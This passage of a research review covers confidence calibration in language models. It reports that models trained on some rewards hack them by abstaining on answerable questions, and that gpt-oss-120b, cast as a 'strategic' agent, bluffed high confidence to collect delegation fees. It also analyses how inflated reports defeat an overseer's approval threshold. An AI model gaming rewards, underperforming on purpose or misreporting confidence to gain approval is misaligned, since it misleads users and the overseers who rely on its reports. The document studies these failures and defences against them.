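These conditions are closely related to the t/(1 − t) penalty for wrong answers described earlier. Suppose, as in BAS, that each user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least the user's threshold t. If the model honestly states the probability p that its answer is correct, an accepted answer scores (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, which is never negative because p is at least t. A rejected answer scores 0. An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore never scores lower on average, either for one user or across users with different thresholds.

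Weighting all thresholds equally gives BAS, so BAS would also work as a reward. Weighting them by 2(1 − t), which gives lenient users more influence, gives the Brier reward with the correctness bonus. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting the three conditions is an average of this kind, plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones.

### Do models find the loophole?

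Tan and colleagues trained three small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B). They ran Qwen 2.5 on two sets of mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two of the articles supplied. They also ran it on a modified version of HotpotQA, in which they removed two articles per question. A third of the questions kept both relevant articles, a third lost one, and a third lost both. The model could answer the last group only from memory.

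With a pure Brier or pure logarithmic reward, Qwen 2.5's accuracy was at most 0.03% on every dataset and at every level of difficulty. The other rewards produced these accuracies on modified HotpotQA:

| Reward | Both articles present | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
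| Correctness + logarithmic | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Correctness + logarithmic / ln 202 | 0.627 | 0.420 | 0.209 |

The doubled penalty reduced the model's right answers by about 16% on the easiest questions and 54% on the hardest, where theory predicts the greatest benefit from giving up. At the last step of training, the model named a production company in all eight responses to one question, with confidence between 60 and 70. On another question, it wrote "Unknown" or something similar six times with confidence 0, and guessed "Hog" twice with confidence 60 and 70. On a third, it gave up all eight times.

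The developers had rewarded right answers, but the model stopped giving more than half of the right answers it could have found. "Unknown" might still be preferable to a guess when the articles are missing. By choosing the size of the penalty, the developers had also set a threshold of one half for attempting a question, perhaps without noticing.

The usual measures of confidence can make a hacked model look better. On modified HotpotQA, Gemma 4 had a Brier score of 0.124 and an AUROC of 0.90 under the doubled penalty, compared with 0.212 and 0.73 under the ordinary Brier reward with the bonus. But its accuracy was only 29.8%, compared with 41.9%. Wrong answers given at confidence 0 improve both confidence measures because they are easy to predict and to separate from right ones. Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem either, because gains on easy questions during training can offset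 losses on hard ones. Developers should therefore track accuracy by difficulty.

Models didn't always exploit a hackable reward. On the original HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 got 65.1% right with the doubled penalty and 64.7% with the logarithmic reward, compared with 65.7% when trained for correctness alone. On the hardest third of one mathematics set, its accuracy was 31.9% with the doubled penalty and 32.3% when trained for correctness alone, although its chance of solving many of those problems must have been below one half. On the other mathematics set, its accuracy fell to almost zero with either hackable reward. Qwen 3 showed no sign of hacking on that set and abstained on fewer than 1% of questions. Gemma 4 did slightly better on modified HotpotQA with the logarithmic reward than when trained for correctness alone.

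Tan and colleagues do not establish when hacking occurs. It may partly depend on which responses the model happens to write, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce those. Under the doubled penalty, a question with a 0.4 chance of success earns −0.08. Raising the chance to 0.45 improves this to −0.045, and giving up improves it to 0. A model that never tries giving up will keep improving its answers, even though giving up would earn more.

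An experiment by Damani and colleagues fits this explanation. They showed a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed the model to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. When trained with a logarithmic reward and a correctness bonus, the model answered −1 nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to zero with a perfect ECE. When the Brier reward replaced the logarithmic one, the model got 34.4% right with an ECE of 0.02.

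Training with the logarithmic reward on modified HotpotQA produced no such collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier reward. However, every question in this test came with both relevant articles, so the results couldn't show whether the model had learned to give up when articles were missing.

### What the combined reward achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions with the Brier reward and the correctness bonus. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

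| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It also improved discrimination, which recalibration with an increasing map can't do. AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere, compared with 0.50 in both cases for correctness-only training. After similar training on mathematics, ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for correctness-only training.

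The classifier in the third row is a scoring layer, a second model of the same size that reads the first model's solution and predicts whether it is right. On HotpotQA it did almost as well as training the model itself, but its AUROC elsewhere was only 0.58, and it requires running two large models.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

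They also tried two simpler kinds of training. In the first, they took a model already trained for correctness and applied a pure Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. This training could not change the answer, so the assumption behind the proof held again. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. In the second, the reward gave half a point for abstaining. ECE was 0.31 when they later asked the model for a confidence, probably because such a reward only teaches the model whether its chance of being correct is above or below one threshold.

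An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Damani and colleagues note that the trained model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to one question.

Even a reward that meets all three conditions can lower accuracy. The conditions describe which behaviour gets the highest reward, but training may not produce that behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that rewards with heavier penalties for overconfidence made models less overconfident, but tended to make them learn correct answers more slowly. On the harder mathematics set, Qwen 2.5 got 33.1% of the easiest problems right when trained on BAS, compared with 53.1% when trained on correctness alone. They suggest that such rewards favour low-confidence responses early in training, and that because these responses are less often right, the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

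The ordinary Brier reward with the bonus also gives a model little incentive to attempt hard questions. An honest attempt with a 0.1 chance of success earns only 0.01 more than abstaining. Under this reward, Qwen 3 abstained on 25% of the hardest HotpotQA questions, compared with 6% when trained for correctness alone, and its accuracy on them was 18.9% instead of 21.3%.

Training also sometimes produced confidence scores that didn't match the rest of the response. In a few runs, Qwen 2.5's average confidence settled near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. One response stated that the answer came directly from a source but gave a confidence of 10 out of 100. Tan and colleagues think the model probably treated the scale as running from 0 to 10. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs, but it shows that a proper reward doesn't guarantee an honest report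 at the end of training.

### What the model learns about itself

Because performance drops on unfamiliar questions, it is unclear what calibration training teaches. A model could learn to recognise its own errors in general, or how well it does on the kinds of questions in the training set.

Yax and colleagues separated these possibilities in their study of ten models. They used multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning, so accuracy on a question was the probability the model gave to the right option. They trained an added predictor, along with small adjustments to the model's parameters, to output that probability before the model answered. This is a more direct training signal than a reward for each response. On new topics, the models' written confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, while the trained predictor's output had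 a correlation of 0.73.

They then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, which they measured by how concentrated the probabilities were:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A model that gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88, whether or not the 0.97 option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

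On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's accuracy was often lower. To predict less than 25%, the model would need some sign that its chosen option was wrong, and that sign would also be a reason to choose another option.

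Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with predictions correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The new arithmetic questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical topics differed considerably from each other. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and science, the predictions again followed consistency. Across all the datasets, predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as questions became less similar to the training data.

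Early in training, the models seem to have learned to estimate how concentrated their own answers are, which they can do for any question. Later, they seem to have learned from the marks how well they do on particular kinds of question. This second kind of knowledge can reveal consistent errors, but only on questions similar to those someone has marked.

A false belief, such as a wrong date that the training text often repeated, can look the same from inside the model as a true one, and Yax and colleagues conclude that such errors may be undetectable that way. Repeated sampling can also miss them. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, three further samples all agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight.

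That small study also gives a reason not to treat all stated confidence as a measure of consistency. On its 100 trivia questions, written confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement among the samples did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790. Three extra samples are a crude measure of consistency, but the written confidence may also have reflected other clues, such as how obscure the question was. Yax and colleagues' models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger models that check their work might catch more of these errors.

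A confidence score that follows consistency may be close to an honest report, since the model's information supports the wrong date. But the high confidence still misleads the reader, and more training on marked trivia wouldn't correct this for questions about tax law. That would require marked answers about tax law, used in training or in a scoring layer.

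## What happens when reporting high confidence brings a benefit?

A model that accurately estimates its chance of success may still benefit from misreporting it. A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that an honest report is the best choice when the report also determines whether a program uses an answer or a user hands over a task. This matters for a language model if training, selection or a prompt favours reports that win approval.

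### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster for the probability of rain before a civic ceremony. If the probability is high enough, the mayor rents a banquet hall instead of using the park. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would like the mayor to rent it.

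Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 0.5 or more and pays the forecaster by Brier score, and the rental is worth 0.04 to the forecaster in the same units. A forecaster who believes p but states r raises the expected Brier loss by (r − p)². If the forecaster believes 0.4, stating 0.5 adds 0.01 to the expected loss and gains 0.04. If the forecaster believes 0.2, stating 0.5 adds 0.09, which is more than the rental is worth, so it is better to state 0.2. Every belief between 0.3 and 0.5 leads to the same false forecast of 0.5.

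The remedy is to deduct 0.04 from the forecaster's pay whenever the mayor rents the hall. This cancels the benefit and leaves only the Brier score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form, a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision. The mayor can make the deduction afterwards, without announcing the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction helps less, because a forecaster who can guess roughly where it lies still gains by exaggerating near it.

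The mayor has to know what the rental is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor knows only that it is worth between 0.03 and 0.05 and deducts 0.04, an incentive of up to 0.01 remains, so the forecaster can gain by moving a forecast by at most 0.1. The harm is small because only a forecaster whose belief is near 0.5 can gain by crossing the threshold, and at such beliefs the park and the hall are almost equally good choices. Boutilier proves general limits on both the change in the forecast and the resulting harm.

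### Why the best approval rule invites exaggeration

An overseer usually can't charge a language model for approval. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study what an overseer can do instead. In their setup, a model has access to its chance of success, p, and reports a confidence, r, when it requests permission to act without human review. An earlier stage, such as the training pipeline, has already fixed how the report is scored for accuracy, so the overseer chooses only how approval depends on r.

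Let a success gain the overseer 3 points, a failure cost 7, and a human doing the task gain 0. Approval is then worth 3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7 on average, so the overseer wants to approve whenever p is above 0.7. If approval is worth 0.04 to the model in Brier units, its best report is the r that maximizes

0.04 × (probability of approval) − (r − p)²

If the overseer ignores the report, the model gains nothing by misreporting its confidence, but the overseer can't select good requests either. The overseer could instead approve with probability r. The model's best report is then p + 0.02, and the overseer could recover p by subtracting 0.02. But this rule approves requests with a 0.3 chance of success about a third of the time. The overseer wants the probability of approval to be 0 below 0.7 and 1 above it, which a straight line can't achieve. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, unless approval is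 worth too much to the model, the overseer's best rule is never a straight line and always makes some honest reports suboptimal, so the overseer's own best choice causes the inflation.

A threshold of 0.7 doesn't limit approval to answers with at least a 0.7 chance of being correct. When approval is worth 0.04, a model with a 0.5 chance can report 0.7 and break even, because exaggerating raises its expected penalty by 0.2² = 0.04. Every answer with a chance above 0.5 is therefore approved. The same problem can undermine a threshold that an engineer certified on graded answers before the reports affected approval. If chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, answers with honest reports of 0.7 or more have a 15% error rate. Once the threshold takes effect and models exaggerate to reach it, the error rate among approved answers rises to 25%.

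The overseer can correct for this by raising the bar by the largest exaggeration that approval is worth:

bar = break-even chance + √benefit = 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9

| Chance of success | Report with a bar at 0.7 | Result | Report with a bar at 0.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | rejected | 0.45 | rejected |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | approved | 0.60 | rejected |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | approved | 0.90 | approved |
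| 0.95 | 0.95 | approved | 0.95 | approved |

With the bar at 0.9, a model with a 0.6 chance would have to exaggerate by 0.3, which costs 0.09 and gains only 0.04. Models with chances between 0.7 and 0.9 exaggerate to 0.9, and those above 0.9 pass honestly. The overseer approves exactly the requests with chances above 0.7, as if p were visible. (At exactly 0.7, the model gains nothing either way.)

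The raised bar therefore selects the right requests even though the reports are neither honest nor calibrated. If chances of success are spread evenly, requests reported at 0.9 succeed only 80% of the time, and no report falls between 0.7 and 0.9. If an engineer responds by recalibrating 0.9 to 0.8 and lowering the bar to match, models with chances from 0.6 upwards will state 0.8 to get approval, and the bar will again approve the wrong requests. Recalibration also can't separate a model with a 0.71 chance from one with a 0.89 chance, because both state 0.9.

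In this example, the probability of approval can rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.8 to 1 at 0.9, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at 0.9. A model with a 0.65 chance of being right could then report 0.85 to get a half chance of approval, but it would lose 0.04 in expected score and gain 0.02 from the possible approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule with a smaller maximum slope selects perfectly, though a rule whose maximum slope is slightly too small loses very little.

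### What the overseer has to know

To set the bar, the overseer needs the break-even chance, the scoring formula, and the value of approval to the model relative to its score. The bar doesn't depend on how many requests are good or bad.

The value of approval is the hardest of the three to determine, because it depends on how the model was trained. A bar at 0.9 admits every chance above 0.9 − √benefit. If the benefit is 0.09, the bar admits requests with chances as low as 0.6. If it is 0.01, models with chances between 0.7 and 0.8 would lose more score by exaggerating than approval is worth, so they report honestly and miss out on approval they should have had. The correct bar also depends on the scoring formula. Under the logarithmic score, with the same break-even chance and benefit, it is about 0.82.

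If approval brings a large enough benefit, no confidence threshold can screen out every model that should be rejected. Under the Brier score, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right can lose at most (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on average by exaggerating, which happens when it claims certainty. If the benefit exceeds 0.09, some models below 0.7 will claim certainty too. At a benefit of 0.16, every model above 0.6 will. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest random approval as a fallback. If the overseer approves a report of 1 only 0.09/0.16 = 56% of the time and rejects every lower report, the expected benefit of claiming certainty falls to 0.09. Only models above 0.7 then gain by claiming certainty, but the overseer rejects 44% of the good requests.

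The limit is tightest when failures are very harmful. If the break-even chance is 0.99, the benefit can be at most 0.01² = 0.0001. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because a wrong claim of certainty receives an infinite penalty. But with a benefit of 0.04, the threshold would be about 0.99993, which a model that writes whole percentages can't distinguish from 1.

Developers can also reduce the benefit by giving accuracy more weight in training. Doubling the weight on the Brier loss cuts the benefit from 0.04 to 0.02 and lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.84. However, the same change can reward a model for failing on purpose, as it did for some models trained this way.

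Inflated reports still do harm if anyone else relies on the number. Lovén and Tarkoma mention a clinician reading a triage score, someone averaging forecasts, and prices based on reported risk. These uses require the number itself to be accurate. The clinician, for example, sees 0.9 and has no threshold with which to reinterpret it.

One way to restore honesty is to base decisions on other evidence, such as the model's track record. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) takes this approach and reports that changing only an AI's stated confidence had effectively no effect on how much authority it received. This follows from the design, since the policy didn't use stated confidence as evidence. But the overseer also loses any information that the stated confidence carries about the particular task.

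### When only reputation restrains the reporter

Many users cannot score a model's confidence, but they can stop using a model that disappoints them. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) ask whether the threat of losing users is enough to keep confidence reports honest.

The game has two rounds. In each, the user has a task worth 1 point if someone completes it. Doing it personally takes effort worth 0.5 points and always works. Delegating it to an AI agent requires a fee of 0.1 points and may fail, so delegating is better only if the agent's chance of success is above 0.6. The agent learns whether the task is easy for it (a 0.85 chance of success) or hard (a 0.15 chance) and reports one of those two numbers. It collects the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails.

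The user doesn't know whether the agent is able or weak, or whether it is honest or strategic. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a weak one 20%. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. After each round, the user updates their beliefs about the agent's ability and honesty, but if they didn't delegate the task, they don't see whether the agent would have succeeded.

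Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing) in this game. If the user believed that even strategic agents told the truth, they would take every high report to mean an easy task and attribute any failure to the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong. A strategic agent could then bluff on a hard task, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation for honesty. In the last round, it has no future fees to protect anyway.

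How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on its reputation and its patience. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always bluffs. If one failure would end that trust, bluffing on a hard task earns this round's fee but has a 0.85 chance of losing the next round's fee. With weight δ on the first round and 1 − δ on the second, the agent does better by always bluffing when δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ), or δ above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It doesn't stop, because the user would then go back to treating failures as bad luck.

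An agent might also understate its confidence. This can benefit the agent only if the user treats low reports as better evidence of an easy task than high ones. Arghal and colleagues show that this happens only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

### A language model in the game

To test this, Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's place. The prompt explained the rules and gave the user's current beliefs, the weight on each round and the model's true chance of success on the task. Not knowing its chances therefore couldn't explain any false report the model made.

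The experiment covered 100 combinations of beliefs and weights, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks in each. The model claimed high confidence on 98.3% of the easy tasks. It also did so on 56% of the hard tasks, even though it had just read that it would probably fail them.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In the 16 combinations where the user trusted the agent and the first round had the most weight, a strategic agent should always bluff, but the model did so 71.6% of the time. The shortfall seems to come from mispredicting the user rather than from reluctance to mislead. The prompt required the model to state the total payoff it expected from each report, and when the two totals differed, it chose the report with the larger total 95.2% of the time. But in cases where the user would always accept a high report, the model predicted acceptance only 67.8% of the time. A model that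 predicted the user's response more accurately might therefore bluff more.

The rate also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Across five versions describing the same game, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks. The headline figure comes from the version with the least bluffing. Arghal and colleagues discarded the results of a sixth, sparser version because the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth.

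In a second experiment, the model judged its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. It answered each question twice, once with a plain request for its confidence and once inside the game, where it could state any confidence from 0 to 1. The table covers 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
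| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between the two | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Mean confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy at confidence of 0.9 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but only a little over a third of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, and Arghal and colleagues could not determine why the game made the answers worse. Shortening the prompt or allowing longer replies didn't remove the drop in accuracy. The doubling is therefore weaker evidence of exaggeration than it first appears.

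The loss of discrimination is clearer evidence that the reports changed. In the game, 56% of all reports were exactly 1, so they separated right answers from wrong ones much less well. When the model's plain confidence in an answer was below 0.6, it reported at least 0.6 in the game 65% of the time. Some of that rise could be noise, because questions selected for one unusually low report tend to get a higher one the next time.

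### Lost information and exploitation

A user who knows that an agent bluffs can avoid only some of the harm. A simplified one-round version of the game shows why. Suppose every agent is strategic, reports all easy tasks as easy, and bluffs on 56% of hard ones. The table gives the user's average payoff per task.

| | Able agent (80% easy) | Weak agent (20% easy) |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.500 | 0.500 |
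| Honest agent | 0.700 | 0.550 |
| Bluffing agent, user believes the reports | 0.650 | 0.348 |
| Bluffing agent, user knows how often it bluffs | 0.650 | 0.500 |

With the able agent, a high report still means a 76% chance of success, so even an informed user should delegate. The user loses 0.05 per task compared with an honest agent, because the user can no longer tell from the report which tasks are hard. Knowing that the agent bluffs doesn't help, since a bluff looks the same as an honest high report.

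When the weak agent reports high confidence, its chance of success is only 37%. A user who believes the report loses 0.202 per task. An informed user would stop delegating and lose only the 0.05 advantage that an honest agent would have offered. The other 0.152 is exploitation, which the user can avoid by understanding how the agent reports.

Arghal and colleagues did the full calculation over two rounds, with a mix of honest and strategic agents that matched the user's beliefs. With the measured bluffing, a trusting user lost 68% of what they would have gained from an honest agent. Lost information accounted for 71% of that loss and exploitation for the other 29%. The share from lost information rose from 59% when the user thought 10% of agents were honest to 95% when they thought 90% were. Warning users would therefore recover less than a third of the loss on average.

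The total loss is less certain than the distinction, because about two thirds of it falls in the second round, where Arghal and colleagues assumed that strategic agents always bluff instead of measuring what the model would do.

### Do deployed models have these incentives?

In the experiments, the incentive came from the prompt, which described the fee, told the model to maximize its payoff and called the model "STRATEGIC". The results show that a model can have access to an accurate probability and still misreport it when its instructions make misreporting profitable. A company that earned money from each delegated task could exploit this with a system prompt that its users never see.

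The experiments don't show that gpt-oss-120b has a trained disposition to win tasks without being told to. No condition kept the fee but removed the label "strategic", so the model may have been following the role it was given. It was overconfident by 0.096 when asked plainly, but ordinary miscalibration is enough to explain that. The experiments also cover only one model, which is well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

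For training to create such a disposition, reports have to influence decisions, and those decisions have to affect which behaviour training rewards. Examples of the first condition are easy to find. A program with a confidence threshold responds to the report by design, and people respond to it too. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an exploratory study of 210 people working on a puzzle with an AI, hedging affected how confident the AI seemed and what people decided.

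Evidence for the second part is thinner. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that human raters tend to prefer confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct. Its own training reward counts words such as "definitely" and "no doubt", so it assumes that preference and can't confirm it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty, which teaches models to sound sure, but it doesn't measure this effect. Accuracy-only benchmarks favour guessing over abstaining, as *Why language models hallucinate* argues, but they give no extra credit for stating high confidence.

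Training agents behind an approval gate could create a much more direct incentive to exaggerate. Suppose developers let an agent act only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. An approved success earns 1 point, a rejected request earns nothing, and a Brier loss applies either way. An agent with a 0.5 chance of success gains 0.5 points on average by stating 0.9, while its expected Brier loss rises by only 0.16. Exaggerating to 0.9 improves the expected score at any chance of success above about 0.33. Raising the threshold wouldn't remove the incentive, because even claiming certainty adds only 0.09 to the expected loss of an agent with a 0.7 chance.

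Developers could avoid this by ignoring stated confidence when deciding which attempts count during training, and applying the gate only when the model is in use. Stated confidence would then affect the reward only through the score. This works only if no one later trains the model on results the gate has filtered, because the gate's approval would then affect the reward again.

An operator can also check whether a model is adjusting its reported confidence to meet the bar for approval. Lovén and Tarkoma's theory predicts that reports will cluster at the bar and that there will be an empty stretch just below it. If the operator tells the model that the bar is 0.7 for some tasks and 0.9 for similar ones, a model that exaggerates to gain approval should shift its reports with the bar, while one that is merely overconfident should report about the same confidence under both.

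## Does scoring the number control the wording?

The tests and rewards described so far apply to a number that a program can compare with a threshold, but people mostly read sentences. Suppose a model writes "The treaty dates from 1848" with a confidence of 0.95, and a recalibration map lowers the number to 0.6. The sentence is still a flat assertion, so a reader who skips the number sees no sign of the correction.

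Scoring the number doesn't train the model to change its wording. At a stated confidence of 0.6, "It was certainly 1848" and "It may have been 1848" get the same Brier score. If human raters also reward an assured tone, as some researchers suspect, training could produce accurate numbers alongside overconfident prose.

### Measuring how sure a text sounds

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, studied this gap by comparing a model's confidence with its linguistic assertiveness, or how sure its text sounds. Earlier tools for measuring assertiveness used lists of hedging words or a classifier trained on news and scientific articles. The researchers collected 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and model-written text, and had fourteen people rate the texts' assertiveness. A version of GPT-4o trained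 on these ratings predicted them with less than half the squared error of the earlier tools.

GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained each verdict and gave a number for its uncertainty. After these numbers were corrected with Platt scaling, the rank correlation between the corrected confidence and the assertiveness of the explanation was only 0.3.

In a survey, 467 Americans rated the assertiveness of such explanations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.145 with the model's confidence. That figure overstates the mismatch, because the researchers had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation, which changed the tone but not the confidence. For the versions of medium assertiveness, the correlation was 0.194, which is still weak. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out constant exaggeration, since every sentence could still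 sound 30 percentage points too sure.

Automatic measures of assertiveness are now about as good as a single human rater. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested eight models as judges on the same 800 texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best without extra training, correlating at 0.68 with the average human rating. Individual raters in the original study averaged about 0.7. Fine distinctions are harder. In the survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, the automatic score correlated at 0.59 with readers' ratings overall, but at only 0.05 among the least assertive explanations.

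### What a model means by "probably"

A model might use hedging words differently from people but still use them consistently. If "perhaps" always went with a confidence of 0.9, a layer could translate it. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

They first estimated the model's internal confidence in each sentence by sampling 20 more answers to the same question. Another model judged each sample, which counted as 0 if it supported the sentence, 1 if it contradicted it and 0.5 if it did neither. The confidence is 1 minus the average of these values. For example, if 12 samples support the sentence, 4 contradict it and 4 do neither, the confidence is 1 − (4 + 2)/20 = 0.7.

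The marker internal confidence (MIC) of a phrase is the average of these values over all S sentences in which the model used the phrase on a given dataset:

MIC = (1/S) × Σ confidence(sentence)

The table gives the MIC of four phrases for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. PopQA questions, like those in SimpleQA, are about obscure facts, and SciQ questions are about school science.

| Phrase | SimpleQA | PopQA | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
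|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

This model's confidence varies more with the dataset than with the phrase it uses. Its confidence is much higher when it says "possibly" in a science answer than when it says "probably" in an answer about an obscure fact.

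The other models had similar problems. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's MIC to predict the confidence behind new sentences from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets it was between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error, for example, rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A dictionary of a model's phrases is therefore specific to a task, much like a recalibration map.

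Most models seemed to rank phrases in a similar order across datasets, but this was largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, GPT-5's average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.83 to 0.33, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The ranking is stable mainly in how it separates hedged sentences from unhedged ones.

Some of the instability may come from the prompt, which included an instruction to convey uncertainty by hedging. Qwen3-32B called it "likely" that the gas in fizzy drinks is carbon dioxide, although its internal confidence was 1. A model that hedges because of an instruction will attach "likely" even to answers with high internal confidence, especially on easy datasets. Internal confidence also measures only agreement among samples, so a high MIC doesn't mean the answers were right.

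### What readers understand

Readers interpret these phrases differently. Liu and Cohan reproduce results from a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider that asked people what probability each phrase suggests.

| Phrase | Median reading | Range for the middle half of readers |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| highly likely | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| we believe | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
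| probably | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| about even | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |
| unlikely | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

A typical reader who takes "probably" to mean 0.7 would underestimate Qwen3-32B's internal confidence by 26 percentage points on SciQ and overestimate it by 12 points on SimpleQA. Readers also differ. If two people act on anything above 0.65, one who reads "probably" as 0.75 will act on the answer, but one who reads it as 0.6 won't. No choice of phrase can fix this difference for both of them. Studies cited by Ghafouri and colleagues find that how people read a phrase also depends on context and expertise.

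Putting a number in the sentence removes only some of the ambiguity. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that "I think there is an 80% chance" might describe how sure the model is or how often such answers are right. An honest report gives the model's confidence, and a calibrated report gives the frequency of correct answers.

### Correcting the phrases

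*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) deals with disagreement among readers by giving each phrase a probability distribution instead of a single value. "Maybe", for example, could have a hump-shaped distribution centred on 0.5.

1. Give each phrase a distribution, for example by fitting a curve to survey answers.
2. Compute the ECE on marked answers, spreading each answer over several bins. If "likely" has 30% of its distribution between 0.6 and 0.7, an answer with that phrase counts as 0.3 of an answer in that bin.
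3. For every pair of phrases, calculate how much the ECE would change if the second replaced the first.
4. Find the set of replacements with the lowest total cost, with a penalty for changing how often each phrase appears. This is an optimal transport problem, the kind of mathematics used to plan the cheapest way to move goods between places.
5. Apply the replacements to new answers. A replacement can be partial, such as changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe".

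Wang and colleagues first tried this method on radiologists, using 2,662 pairs of reports in which a CT scan checked an earlier chest X-ray. The radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". For fluid in the lungs, the method recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". A doctor can follow that advice more easily than an instruction to divide the log-odds by two, although the study did not test whether doctors would follow it.

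They also had language models choose from 12 phrases when answering TruthfulQA. The last column of the table is the Brier score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | Brier, constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
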